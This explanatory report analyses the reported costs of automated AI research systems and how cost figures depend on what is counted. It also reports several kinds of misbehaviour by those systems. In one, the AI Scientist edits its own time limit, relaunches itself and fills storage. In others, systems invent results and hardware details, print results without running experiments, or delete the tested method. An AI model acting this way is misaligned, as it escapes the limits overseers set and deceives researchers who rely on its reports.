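# What AI scientist systems and automated research agents are reported to cost per project

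## What makes up the cost of an automated research project?

An end-to-end research system is software that uses language models to take a project from an idea, through experiments, to a written result. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university groups introduced The AI Scientist in 2024, and many other systems have since followed its pattern. Most work on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory.

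Developers of automated research systems often publish a cost alongside their results, in dollars per paper, per idea, per experiment or per hour of an agent's work. The best known is the AI Scientist's figure of roughly $15 per paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats it in its opening line. Any such figure depends on which expenses the developers counted and what they divided the total by.

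### From idea to reviewed paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the later paper on the AI Scientist, gives enough detail to follow one project through. A user names a subfield of machine learning. A language model proposes research directions, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and adds them to an archive. It then searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and discards any idea too close to existing work. These steps involve only text, so they are cheap. Two studies of idea generation, *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), report their costs in fractions of a dollar or in cents.

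The experiments come next. The model now works as an agent, running in a loop in which it uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The code around the model, which supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits, is called the harness. In the simpler version of the AI Scientist, the agent starts from a human-written template that already reproduces a known training run, and carries out its plan in order. In the other version, it writes its own code and explores by tree search, trying several variants of an experiment, keeping the best and building the next round from it. The search has four stages: getting a first version working, tuning the settings, running the planned experiments, and running ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. The model must write code for every branch and a processor must run it, so each branch adds to both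 the model and computing costs. Yamada and colleagues also found that papers scored better when the search had more branches to try, which gives developers a reason to spend more on both.

The system then fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and plots, and searches Semantic Scholar again for citations, in 20 rounds. *PaperOrchestra* (2026) puts the writing stage of the AI Scientist's second version at about 40 to 45 model calls and 35 minutes. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper, and a model acting as conference chair weighs them and accepts or rejects it.

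Experiments often take the largest share of the money, but whether language models or other computing costs more depends on the field. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that revises machine learning papers in response to criticism, most of the expense came from the language model's work while carrying out experiments, and little came from generating reviews. In *MatHarness* (2026), which studies materials by simulating the behaviour of their electrons, the simulations cost far more than the models that planned and audited them. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) estimates that its model costs are highest before the experiments, when 20 agents build a structured picture of the research field.

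Kong and colleagues divide the research lifecycle into eight stages, including peer review, revision and publicity after the paper is written. They observe that most end-to-end systems concentrate on producing the work and writing it up, and that far fewer include serious validation. They also describe how a weak idea leads to irrelevant experiments, and how incorrect code leads to misleading results that are then polished in the writing stage. A project that goes wrong at the first stage can therefore still incur the cost of all the others.

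### Tokens and list prices

Model providers bill by the token, a unit of text equal to about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The list price is the public price per million tokens for using a model through its provider's programming interface (API). Output, which is everything the model writes, has a higher list price than input, which is everything it reads.

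Token prices vary widely between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists late-2026 prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for that model, the company's strongest on general sale. *Distill, Debate, Discover* used October 2026 prices of $0.20 and $1.20 for the much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic estimates that a research paper PDF comes to about 125,000 tokens. At these prices, reading one such paper costs $1 with Fable 5.2 and 2.5 cents with Luna, if Luna splits text into tokens in the same way.

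Anthropic also gives a sample bill for one hour of coding by its model Claude Opus 5. The session uses 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million and 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million. An $0.08 charge for running the session brings the total to $0.705. Calculated from these figures, output makes up less than a quarter of the tokens but more than half of the bill.

Input tends to drive the cost of a research agent, because the model retains nothing between calls and the harness has to resend the record of the work so far at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found this pattern in coding agents. Providers reduce the cost by charging less for cached tokens, which are input text that the provider has already processed and the harness sends again. For Fable 5.2, the reduced rate is $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Cached tokens made up about 95% of all tokens in the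 software engineering work that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) measured, and *Agentic-imodels* (2026) warns against assuming that cached and fresh tokens represent the same amount of computing. A total such as "two billion tokens" is therefore little help in estimating cost without a breakdown.

Multiplying tokens by list price can also give a figure different from what the developer paid. Anthropic takes 50% off batch jobs that don't need immediate results and negotiates discounts with large customers, but it charges double for a faster mode of its Opus 5.5 model.

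### GPU-hours

Machine learning experiments run on graphics processors (GPUs), and their use is usually measured in GPU-hours, each equal to one processor used for one hour. The dollar cost depends on the hourly rate, which varies. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026, Nvidia's H100 processor cost $2.74 per GPU-hour in completed rentals from specialist cloud companies, and a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the same processor at $4.72 to $5.19, depending on the region, in rates due for an update in October 2026. An experiment of 100 GPU-hours would cost $274 at the lowest of these rates and $519 at the highest. Because quotes vary so much, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis combines them into an hourly index, which its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index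 methodology* describes as a mean weighted towards the largest cloud companies.

The type of processor affects the price more than the seller does. On the AWS list, the lowest hourly price was $1.48 for the older A100 and $10.58 for the newer B200, about seven times as much. The B200 does more work per hour, but a count of GPU-hours that doesn't name the chip still leaves the price uncertain by roughly that factor. AWS also charges for the whole of a reservation in advance. In its example, a customer reserves four machines for 48 hours each, pays for all 192 machine-hours and uses 188.

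Some papers report the hours without pricing them. *MatHarness* and *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an account of one agent's ten weeks of work on neural network design, are two examples.

### The accounting identity

Tokens and GPU-hours are the two terms that developers find easiest to count. A full account has five:

**cost = (tokens of each kind × their price) + (GPU-hours × hourly rate) + paid tools and data + (human hours × wage) + a share of development**

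Paid tools and data include web searches, for which Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000, licensed datasets, and outside laboratory services. People spend hours choosing the question, watching the agent, helping it when it gets stuck, and reading what it produces. The ten-week study just mentioned reports one to two hours of oversight a day while the agent was active, but gives no dollar value for that time. Development means building the harness, writing the tasks and tests, and making the early attempts that failed.

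Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The second half of harness design*, ask for much the same list but add rework caused by errors. Rework doesn't need a separate term in the identity because it is already counted as extra tokens, GPU-hours and human time.

One component of the cost can also substitute for another. When Yamada and colleagues prepared papers for a conference workshop, people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The paper says that without this selection, the system would still have produced the same papers, but alongside others and "at a greater total cost". A little human time replaced a good deal of machine time, so a bill for the machines alone would reflect the saving but leave out the human work that made it possible.

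The reported unit cost is the sum of whichever of the five terms the developers counted, divided by a unit of account, such as an idea, an experiment, a paper, an agent-hour or a usable result. For example, in *Glite ARF*, Philippov, Katunin and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to develop an entry for a competition on predicting how hard words are for language learners. They report spending $449.69 on calls to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and $48.62 on rented A100 processors, $498.31 in all. These payments to third parties are the first two terms of the identity. They also report about 100 hours of computing on their own machines, but don't put a price on it. The project comprised 273 tasks, so the same bill can be reported as $1.83 per task or $498.31 per competition entry.

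### One run, many unit costs

An invented example with round numbers shows how much the choices can change a cost figure. Suppose a system proposes 50 ideas in one run (one execution from start to stop), tests some of them in experiments, and finishes 10 papers. Two experts then read the papers and check the code. They judge 2 papers sound, meaning that the code does what the paper claims and the results support the conclusion.

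Tokens for the run cost $500: 20 million fresh input tokens at $5 per million ($100), 400 million cached tokens at $0.50 per million ($200) and 8 million output tokens at $25 per million ($200). The run also uses 100 GPU-hours at $4 an hour ($400) and $100 of searches and data. People spend 20 hours supervising the run and checking the papers, which adds $1,000 at $50 an hour. Building the system, including failed trial runs, cost $40,000. The developers expect to use it for 20 runs, so each run's share is $2,000.

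| Expenses counted | Total | Per idea (50) | Per finished paper (10) | Per sound paper (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $500 | $10 | $50 | $250 |
| Tokens, GPU-hours, tools and data | $1,000 | $20 | $100 | $500 |
| The same, plus human hours | $2,000 | $40 | $200 | $1,000 |
| The same, plus a share of development | $4,000 | $80 | $400 | $2,000 |

The cost rises 25-fold along any row, from the idea to the sound paper, for the same run. It rises 200-fold from the top left corner of the table to the bottom right. The last column is the cost per usable result, which is total spending on all attempts divided by the number that meet a stated standard. This column is the hardest to fill in because someone has to check the attempts first.

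Even "cost per idea" is ambiguous. The table divides the cost of the whole run by the number of ideas. A developer could instead count only the tokens used to generate the ideas, perhaps $5 of the $500, and report ten cents per idea. Studies of idea generation measure something close to this second figure, so multiplying their per-idea cost by the number of ideas gives only the cost of generating them.

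The second row of the table is the marginal cost, which is what one more run costs once the system, its tasks and its tests exist. The bottom row is the full cost, which adds a share of development, failed runs, human work and checking. Supervision that every run needs is also a marginal cost, but developers who publish a marginal figure have usually counted only the machines. *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, for example, reports marginal costs per idea. These leave out the cost of building the literature graph that all the ideas share, and they do not fully cover attempts that failed or that the system did not save.

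A laboratory that already has the system and is considering another run needs the marginal cost, with some allowance for variation between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the most expensive runs on a single coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. A funder deciding whether to build such a system needs the full cost, which depends on a forecast of how many runs it will complete. If the developers in the example managed 2,000 runs instead of 20, the development share would drop from $2,000 to $20 per run, and the full cost from $4,000 to $2,020. The 20 human hours would make up almost half of the remaining cost, and they would not shrink in the same way because each new batch of papers needs its own readers.

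## Where does the figure of $15 per paper come from, and does it hold up?

The figure comes from *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, August 2024), which introduced the system. The researchers divided what they had paid for language models by the number of papers the system completed. By that measure the figure holds up fairly well, since the two commercial models they tested average about $13 per paper. But it excludes all human work and the cost of the processors that ran the experiments, which would roughly double the figure at 2026 rental prices.

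The $15 figure that spread is the top of a range. The researchers put the cost at around $10–15 per paper in their results, but wrote "less than $15 per paper" in their abstract. In its announcement, Sakana AI wrote "approximately $15 per paper".

### The first version and its templates

The 2024 system could only work on topics for which someone had already written a template, and Lu and colleagues prepared three. The first trained diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise, on simple two-dimensional shapes such as the outline of a dinosaur. The second trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare and two other collections of text. The third was about grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. All three experiments were tiny by the standards of the field, and training a model on Shakespeare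 takes only a few minutes.

For each run, the researchers supplied one or two example ideas and had the language model generate 50 more. A coding assistant called Aider then edited the template to test each idea that passed the novelty check. It did up to five experiments per idea and tried up to four times to fix code that crashed or ran too long. Yamada and colleagues report a time limit of two hours per experiment.

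These limits kept the cost down, but the system did not always stay within them. When some experiments ran out of time, it rewrote the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone stepped in, and in a third it saved enough copies of a model to fill nearly a terabyte of storage. Lu and colleagues recommend running the system in a restricted environment for safety, which also protects the budget.

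### From run totals to a cost per paper

Lu and colleagues tried four language models on each of the three templates, for a total of twelve runs. For each run, they list the approximate total cost and how many ideas were generated, passed the novelty check, led to working experiments, and became papers. The costs per paper in the table were calculated for this report by dividing each total by the number of papers, which is in brackets. All amounts are in 2024 dollars.

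| Model | Cost per run | Diffusion | Language modelling | Grokking | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $250 | $6.58 (38) | $12.50 (20) | $10.00 (25) | $9.04 (83) |
| GPT-4o | $300 | $18.75 (16) | $18.75 (16) | $23.08 (13) | $20.00 (45) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $120 | $5.71 (21) | $5.71 (21) | $4.00 (30) | $5.00 (72) |
| DeepSeek Coder | $10 | $0.32 (31) | $0.43 (23) | $0.28 (36) | $0.33 (90) |

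The researchers don't say which runs they averaged to get $10–15 per paper. The average is $7.03 across all twelve runs and $9.04 across the Claude runs alone. The Claude and GPT-4o runs together cost about $1,650 for 128 papers, or $12.89 each. That is in the middle of the range, so the estimate probably comes from those runs. Every GPT-4o run cost at least $15 per paper.

The totals are round numbers, and each model has the same total on all three templates, so its cost per paper differs between templates only because it finished different numbers of papers. Claude's language modelling papers cost nearly twice as much each as its diffusion papers because it completed 20 on language modelling and 38 on diffusion.

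A run's total cost covers every idea in it, so the cost per paper already includes the many ideas that failed. Of Claude's 52 ideas on language modelling, 50 passed the novelty check but only 20 led to working experiments. GPT-4o got 30 working experiments from the same template but only 16 papers, because it had trouble writing LaTeX, the typesetting code scientists use for manuscripts. Its papers cost $18.75 each, but would have cost $10 if it had finished all 30 for the same total.

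A manuscript counts as a "completed paper" in these tables if it compiles into a readable document, which is a low bar. Lu and colleagues found that papers written with DeepSeek Coder and Llama often had missing sections and results, and that DeepSeek often failed to use the coding assistant correctly. The 32-cent cost of a DeepSeek paper is therefore not directly comparable to the $12.50 cost of a Claude paper.

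The system's automated reviewer scored the papers on the scale of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose accepted papers average around 6. Average scores per run ranged from 2.00 to 4.05, and only Claude's diffusion run produced a paper that reached 6. The researchers advise against taking the scientific content at face value and suggest treating the papers as hints of ideas to follow up.

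Lu and colleagues put the cost of reviewing at $0.25 to $0.50 per review with GPT-4o and call it negligible. It is small next to Claude's $9, but reviewing DeepSeek's 36 papers on grokking would have cost between $9 and $18, so the $10 total for that run can hardly include the reviews.

### The missing GPU-hours

A run of about fifty ideas took about 12 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, or 96 GPU-hours. The researchers also say they produced hundreds of papers in a week, largely on one such machine. The two statements are consistent, since twelve runs would take six days.

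DeepSeek's $10 total could not have paid for the GPU time. Even if all of it had gone to GPUs, it would have covered only about ten cents per GPU-hour. The totals must therefore include only model fees. Lu and colleagues write that model fees for coding and writing made up most of the cost, and that the cost of computing for experiments was negligible because of the limits they had set.

The computing cost is not negligible at rental prices. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the rate EconoTimes reported for completed H100 rentals in October 2026, a run's 96 GPU-hours would cost $263, slightly more than its Claude fees. *AIProver* (2026), a study of systems that translate mathematics into computer-checkable form, valued its own computing at Amazon's on-demand list price, which was $6.88 per GPU-hour in September 2026. At that rate, the GPU time for a run would cost $660. These are 2026 prices applied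 to work from 2024, so they indicate the size of the omission, not what Sakana AI would have paid at the time.

Lu and colleagues note in a footnote that their experiments were too small to keep the H100s busy, and that cheaper processors would probably have taken about as long. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) values one such processor, the older A100, at $2 per GPU-hour, which it describes as close to the median on-demand price that year. At that rate, the computing for a run would cost $192 if it still took 12 hours.

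The next table adds these three amounts to the model fees. Each figure is the average of a model's three runs, based on Lu and colleagues' totals and assuming 96 GPU-hours per run.

| Model | Model fees only | With A100s at $2.00 | With H100s at $2.74 | With H100s at $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $9.04 | $15.98 | $18.54 | $32.91 |
| GPT-4o | $20.00 | $32.80 | $37.54 | $64.03 |
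| Llama 3.1 405B | $5.00 | $13.00 | $15.96 | $32.52 |
| DeepSeek Coder | $0.33 | $6.73 | $9.10 | $22.35 |
| Claude and GPT-4o together | $12.89 | $21.89 | $25.22 | $43.85 |

Renting H100s at the lower rate raises the average cost per paper for the two commercial models from about $13 to about $25. For the average to stay at $15, a GPU-hour would have to cost less than 47 cents, which is under a quarter of the A100 price. A consumer graphics card might come close to that, and experiments this small might well fit on one. A laboratory with eight idle H100s would pay little beyond electricity, which may be why the researchers called the expense negligible. For anyone who has to rent, the GPU expense is about as large as the model fees.

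Including the cost of processors also narrows the relative cost gap between models. On model fees alone, a GPT-4o paper cost 60 times as much as a DeepSeek paper. With H100s at $2.74 an hour, it cost about four times as much, because both needed the same machine for 12 hours.

The generated papers don't help check any of this. In the one that Lu and colleagues examined most closely, the experiments are described as running on V100s, an older processor, but the system had no information about its hardware and invented the detail.

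### What the second version spends

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) presented a second version, the AI Scientist-v2, which needs no template. A paper in *Nature* by Yamada and colleagues, published in March 2026, covers both versions. Removing the template saves the human work of writing one, but adds the cost of having the system write and debug its own starting code.

The biggest change in cost comes from how much work goes into each paper. The first version worked through about fifty ideas in 12 hours on eight processors and produced between 13 and 38 papers. The second takes from several hours to 15 hours to produce a single paper, a limit the researchers set in 2025. In *Nature*, they give the upper end as more than 15 hours.

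Most of that time goes into the tree search. If the code for a branch runs, a second program plots the results and a model that can read images criticises the plots. If the code crashes or a plot is faulty, the system marks the branch as buggy and may use another branch to repair it. The 2025 settings allow 21 branches in the first of the four stages and 12 in each of the others, for a total of 57, each running for up to an hour. The first version allowed at most 25 attempts per idea, from five experiments with up to four repairs each.

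Two of the stopping rules also push spending up. The first stage ends once a basic version works, and the second ends once results are stable on at least two datasets. But the third and fourth stages, which contain the main experiments and the ablations, end only when the computing budget runs out. If experiments in the third stage finish much sooner than planned, the system suggests making them more complex. The cost of a paper therefore depends largely on the user's settings, and a figure for the second version means little without them.

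The main text and methods section of the *Nature* paper give no cost in dollars, but two second-hand accounts of the software do. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a summary of the code repository, reports that the experiments cost around $15–20 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI Scientist-v2*, a web article, gives the same range and adds a few dollars for generating ideas and about $5 for writing the paper with OpenAI's o1 model. The total is about $20–25 per run plus a few dollars for ideas, compared with an average of $9 for a paper from the first version with an earlier release of the same Claude model.

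That comparison still understates the second version's cost per paper, because a run may not end in a paper. SourcePulse notes that the second version succeeds less often than the first, especially without a strong starting template. The estimate is also based on models from early 2025. For the *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write code and OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and criticise the code, and each model has its own price.

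The estimate seems to cover model fees only, although SourcePulse mentions it in the same sentence as the need for "significant GPU resources". Reserving one H100 for the full 15 hours at $2.74 an hour would add $41, more than all the model fees together. Shorter runs would add much less. *NanoResearch* (2026) later measured a total of $6.04 per topic for the second version under its own test conditions, including processor costs.

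### How three papers reached a workshop

The second version is best known for a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The cost of a run is a poor guide to the cost of that result, because people chose among the system's outputs at several points.

According to the 2025 paper, the system first generated around twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning. The researchers wanted something more applied, so they changed the instructions and obtained about twenty more. They picked three of these forty or so ideas and ran the whole process several times for each, with a different random seed each time, which produced several complete manuscripts per idea. They read these and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the text, code or figures of the submitted papers.

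Reviewers scored one of the three papers 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as they had agreed in advance. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the researchers judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

Yamada and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that the total cost would have been greater without this filtering, that is, if every idea had gone through to a finished paper. But the filtering also cost money, since they had already paid for the manuscripts they discarded. Even two runs for each of the three ideas would make six full runs. At the repository's estimate of $20–25 per run, that is $120–150 in model fees for one paper that passed, and more if they ran each idea more often.

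Calculating the cost per accepted paper requires the success rate, which the experiment was not designed to measure. The 2025 paper states that the aim was to see whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and it leaves the question of how often the system can do so to later work. The researchers suggest that enough runs would have produced similar papers without anyone choosing the ideas, leaving only the final selection to people. That may be true, but it would replace a few minutes of human judgement with an unknown number of runs.

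The human time is missing too. The list of contributions in *Nature* credits several people with reading and validating many generated papers and checking their code. This work was necessary. In the paper that passed, the team found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could seriously affect the results, and that a figure contradicted a claim in the text. The workshop's reviewers still recommended acceptance. In the abstract of *The AI Scientist-v2*, their presentation to the workshop, the researchers call verifying the system's output "time-intensive" but don't say how many hours it took.

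### An independent test

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) recorded the hours they spent on *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They installed the first version of the AI Scientist and ran it on a topic they chose themselves, which was how to reduce the energy used by recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). A third-year computer science undergraduate did the setup and coding. The researchers used GPT-4o as the language model and a simple recommendation algorithm that runs on ordinary processors, so they didn't have to pay for GPUs.

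The system generated ten ideas, and the researchers added the two they had supplied as examples. Five of the twelve failed because the system could not fix errors in its code. The other seven became manuscripts, each with an automated review. OpenAI's fees for all of this came to $42, or $6 per manuscript. That total covers the main experiments but not electricity or the university's computers.

Beel and colleagues' cost of $6 per paper is less than a third of the $18.75 that GPT-4o papers cost on two of Sakana AI's templates. Based on their run totals, Lu and colleagues paid $5.88 for each GPT-4o idea on the diffusion template, and 31% of the ideas became papers. Beel and colleagues paid $3.50 per idea and turned 58% into papers. The lower cost per idea and the higher completion rate contributed about equally to the difference. But Beel and colleagues had only twelve ideas, and two more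 failures would have raised their cost per paper from $6 to $8.40.

The human work took much longer than the fees suggest:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Installing the system | 5 |
| Writing the template | 15 |
| Thinking up example ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results | 10 |
| Total | 30 |

Beel and colleagues report 25 hours excluding installation, or about 3.5 hours per manuscript. Including installation raises this to 4.3 hours. They expect that a second template of the same kind would take less time and a more complex experiment would take more. The 15 hours do not depend on the number of papers, so they would add less time per paper in a run that produced 38 papers from one template than in a run that produced seven. The time spent reading and checking each paper would not fall.

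At any wage above $1.68 an hour, the 25 hours of work cost more than the $42 paid to OpenAI. The researchers had at first assumed that a prompt would be enough to start the system, but it needed a template, and existing code has to be adapted to fit the template's format. This requirement was the largest single item in their account of the work, and the $15 figure does not include it.

They reason that their experiments were simpler than Sakana AI's, so if a simple paper costs $6, the claim of around $15 for a full one "seems realistic". This judgement concerns model fees and extrapolates from cheaper work. They did not repeat Sakana AI's own experiments, and they ran theirs without GPUs, so the test does not measure the cost of GPU time, the largest machine expense that the figure omits.

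They judged the quality of the manuscripts much more harshly. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript cited five sources, and only five of the 34 citations in total were from 2020 or later. The novelty check had passed all twelve ideas, including micro-batching, which is a well-known technique, and the two examples, which the researchers knew were not new.

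Some of the experiments that ran without errors were still worthless. One was meant to compare several settings of a method for testing models with less computation. The system kept the setting at its lowest value and never reran the standard method for comparison, and its results appeared to show an improvement that the method cannot produce. Another manuscript reported success in saving energy because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen. Both count as finished papers in the cost per manuscript.

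Beel and colleagues compare the output to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They think it might pass as coursework if the instructor didn't check the code closely, but that reputable conferences and journals would probably reject it. They also call the cost and speed remarkable, and expect later systems to overcome the faults.

The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it missed the invented results and the missing sections. Its main criticism was that the experiments used a single small dataset, which was the researchers' choice. When the researchers gave it ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted, it rejected nine, and the one it accepted was one the conference had rejected. A person had to check the manuscripts against the code to find the wrong numbers, and that time is part of the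 ten hours in the table.

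## What do other systems that write papers or run studies report?

Developers of other systems report costs ranging from $2.33 to about $1,120 per paper. The lowest figure covers only language model fees for Agent Laboratory, which writes a short study of a question that a person supplies. The highest figure includes processor costs and is for FARS, which chooses its own questions and runs larger experiments. AppliedScientist revises existing papers for about $65 each. The amount of work that goes into each paper explains much more of this 480-fold range than model prices, which account for only a small part.

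### A few dollars for a given question

In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) tested their system on five machine learning questions, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. A person supplies the question, and agents with roles such as PhD student and professor search the literature, plan and run an experiment, and write a report. The researchers ran each question with three OpenAI models and obtained 15 papers without further human help.

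The average paper cost $2.33 with GPT-4o, $7.51 with o1-mini and $13.10 with o1-preview. These are reported as inference costs, meaning fees for running the language models, so any processor time for the experiments is extra. The experiments probably used little processor time, since a whole project with GPT-4o took 19 minutes on average, including seven minutes to run the experiments.

Writing the report accounted for 74% of the GPT-4o bill, compared with 8% for running the experiments. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the length of the document, which the system also edits line by line and scores with an automated reviewer. With o1-mini, preparing the data was the most expensive stage at $3.03, compared with $0.09 with GPT-4o and $0.30 with o1-preview. The agent rewrites its data code until it runs without errors, and o1-mini succeeded at this stage only 80% of the time, so the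 extra cost probably came from repairs.

Ten PhD students reviewed the papers. Their average overall scores were 3.5 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 3.8 for o1-mini and 4.0 for o1-preview, while papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024 averaged 5.85. o1-preview cost more than five times as much as GPT-4o and scored half a point higher, but with five papers per model that difference is uncertain. Human feedback after each stage made a similar difference. Outside reviewers scored those results at 4.38 on average, but the reported costs don't include the time people spent giving feedback.

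Schmidgall and colleagues describe Agent Laboratory's $2.33 as an 84% saving on the AI Scientist's $15. Part of the saving comes from Agent Laboratory doing a smaller job. It started each time from a question a person had already chosen, whereas the AI Scientist's figure also covers ideas that failed. The researchers also intend Agent Laboratory's reports as summaries for a scientist who will scale up the experiment and write the real paper.

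Schmidgall and Moor (*AgentRxiv*, 2025) connected Agent Laboratory to a shared archive so that its agents could read papers from earlier runs. Instead of a question, they gave the agents the goal of raising a small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, by changing the instructions that accompany each problem. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and came up with the ideas themselves. They tested each idea on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, so the experiments needed no rented processors. It is unclear whether the reported costs include the API fees for those tests.

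The reported average cost is $3.11 per paper, with a range from $2.15 to $9.87. The paper's own totals give lower averages. One system working alone wrote 40 papers for $92.00, or $2.30 each, and three systems working in parallel wrote 120 papers for $279.60, or $2.33 each. The reported average time of 1.36 hours per paper matches the 120 parallel papers exactly, but the reported average cost matches neither set. The cost figure may include some of the several other runs the researchers carried out.

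For this project, the cost of the whole series is also more informative than the cost per paper, because each paper was a step towards a better technique. GPT-4o mini scored 70.2% at the start, and the best technique from the 40 papers raised this to 78.2% for $92. The three parallel systems cost about three times as much and reached 79.8%, which is 1.6 percentage points higher. They also made the early gains sooner.

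Neither total includes human checking. Schmidgall and Moor found that some programs printed realistic results without running an experiment, and that the step meant to repair faulty code sometimes deleted the method the code was supposed to test. People therefore checked the code and output by hand before the researchers reported any score.

Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025), in *The Denario project*, applied a similar design to other sciences. A user gives Denario a text description and data, and the system can propose an idea, analyse the data and write the paper. Its examples include studies of the asteroid belt, fertility clinics and fruit bats. Users can choose a different model for each task. By trial and error, the developers settled mostly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini for coding, and Claude or OpenAI's reasoning models for criticism. The cost of a Denario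 paper therefore depends on which models the user chooses. The fees for a run would not include the cost of collecting the data, which somebody else has already paid.

### Sixty-five dollars to revise a paper

Each project in *AppliedScientist* is one existing paper taken through five rounds of revision. The researchers used 30 ICLR submissions, 25 of which the conference had rejected. In each round, an agent responds to a review by editing the code, running new experiments and rewriting the manuscript. An automated reviewer then assesses the new version. The agent may not replace the original authors' idea.

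Each paper cost about $65 and took about 9 hours on one Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. Together, the 30 papers cost roughly $2,000 and used about 270 GPU-hours. The paper reporting these figures doesn't name the model behind the revising agent.

It is also unclear whether the $65 includes GPU time. Most of it was model fees, which suggests that it includes some other cost, but the researchers list the GPU-hours separately from the dollars. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the 9 hours would cost $18, which would bring the total to about $83 if the $65 covers only model fees.

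The $2,000 is 30 papers at about $65 each, so it covers one revision run per paper. But the study compared three kinds of guidance, which were starting from the conference's reviews, starting from an automated review, and repeating the same fixed instruction every round, so the whole study probably cost more than $2,000. The researchers say their budget was the main limit on the study's size, and estimate that 100 papers would have required $6,500 and 900 GPU-hours.

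For this money, the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. The average score from the researchers' own automated reviewer rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Scores from a second automated reviewer, which was not used to guide the revisions, rose less, from 5.50 to 6.15. Both increases are based on the best of five versions, and a user would have to pay for all five to find it.

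### What one FARS paper cost

The Singapore company Analemma ran its Fully Automated Research System, or FARS, in public from 12 February 2026. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, report that it ran for 417 hours, used 21.6 billion tokens and produced 166 papers on machine learning, at a total cost of about $186,000. They give averages of about $1,120 and 130 million tokens per paper.

The figure of about $1,100 that appears in other accounts is therefore the cost of one paper, not of the whole run. Social Science Space (2026) correctly gives the cost as around $1,100 "each". Other figures come from earlier in the same run. Kong and colleagues cite 100 papers, 228 hours and 11.4 billion tokens. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of how people could supervise such systems, analyses the first 103 papers because the run was still going when the study began.

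Subtracting the earlier totals from the final ones shows that FARS used about 155 million tokens per paper for the last 66 papers, up from 114 million for the first 100. The average time between finished papers also rose, from 2.3 hours to 2.9. A single project could take days, but FARS worked on many at once.

Analemma's staff gave FARS nine broad starting topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, but allowed it to go beyond them, and 94 of the 166 papers did. The system chose each research question itself, but a proposal had to fit a fixed computing budget and need no human annotation. Separate agents then planned the experiments, ran them and wrote the paper without human help.

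Tang and colleagues' $186,000 total combines token costs and fees for a cluster of processors, which makes it the most complete machine bill among these systems. The cluster had 160 Nvidia processors of an unspecified type, so over 417 hours it could have supplied up to 66,720 GPU-hours, or about 400 per paper. If Analemma paid for all of those hours at $2 each, the processors cost about $133,000 and the tokens about $53,000. At the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour for an H100, the processors alone would have cost $183,000, leaving only 15 cents per million tokens, which is hard to believe unless the models were very cheap. The company may have paid a lower rate, or only for the hours it used, but the processors could still easily have been the larger expense.

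The total also seems to include projects that never became papers. The finished papers have identifiers up to at least FA0328, which suggests that FARS assigned numbers to about twice as many projects as it completed. The rest may include rejected proposals, which cost little, and failed experiments, which can cost as much as successful ones.

The total excludes human work. People built the system and wrote a library of instructions and tested code examples covering 19 areas of machine learning practice. They also checked selected papers before submitting them to a public archive. The largest excluded item may be the reviewing, for which 55 volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers.

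The reviewers had each paper's code, logs and raw results, and part of their job was to check the paper's claims against this material. They scored papers on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The average paper scored 3.23. Only 16 papers reached 6, and 14 of those had a single reviewer. Reviewers formally recorded integrity problems, such as invented methods or untraceable results, in 39 of the 140 papers.

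### Costs incurred and prices charged

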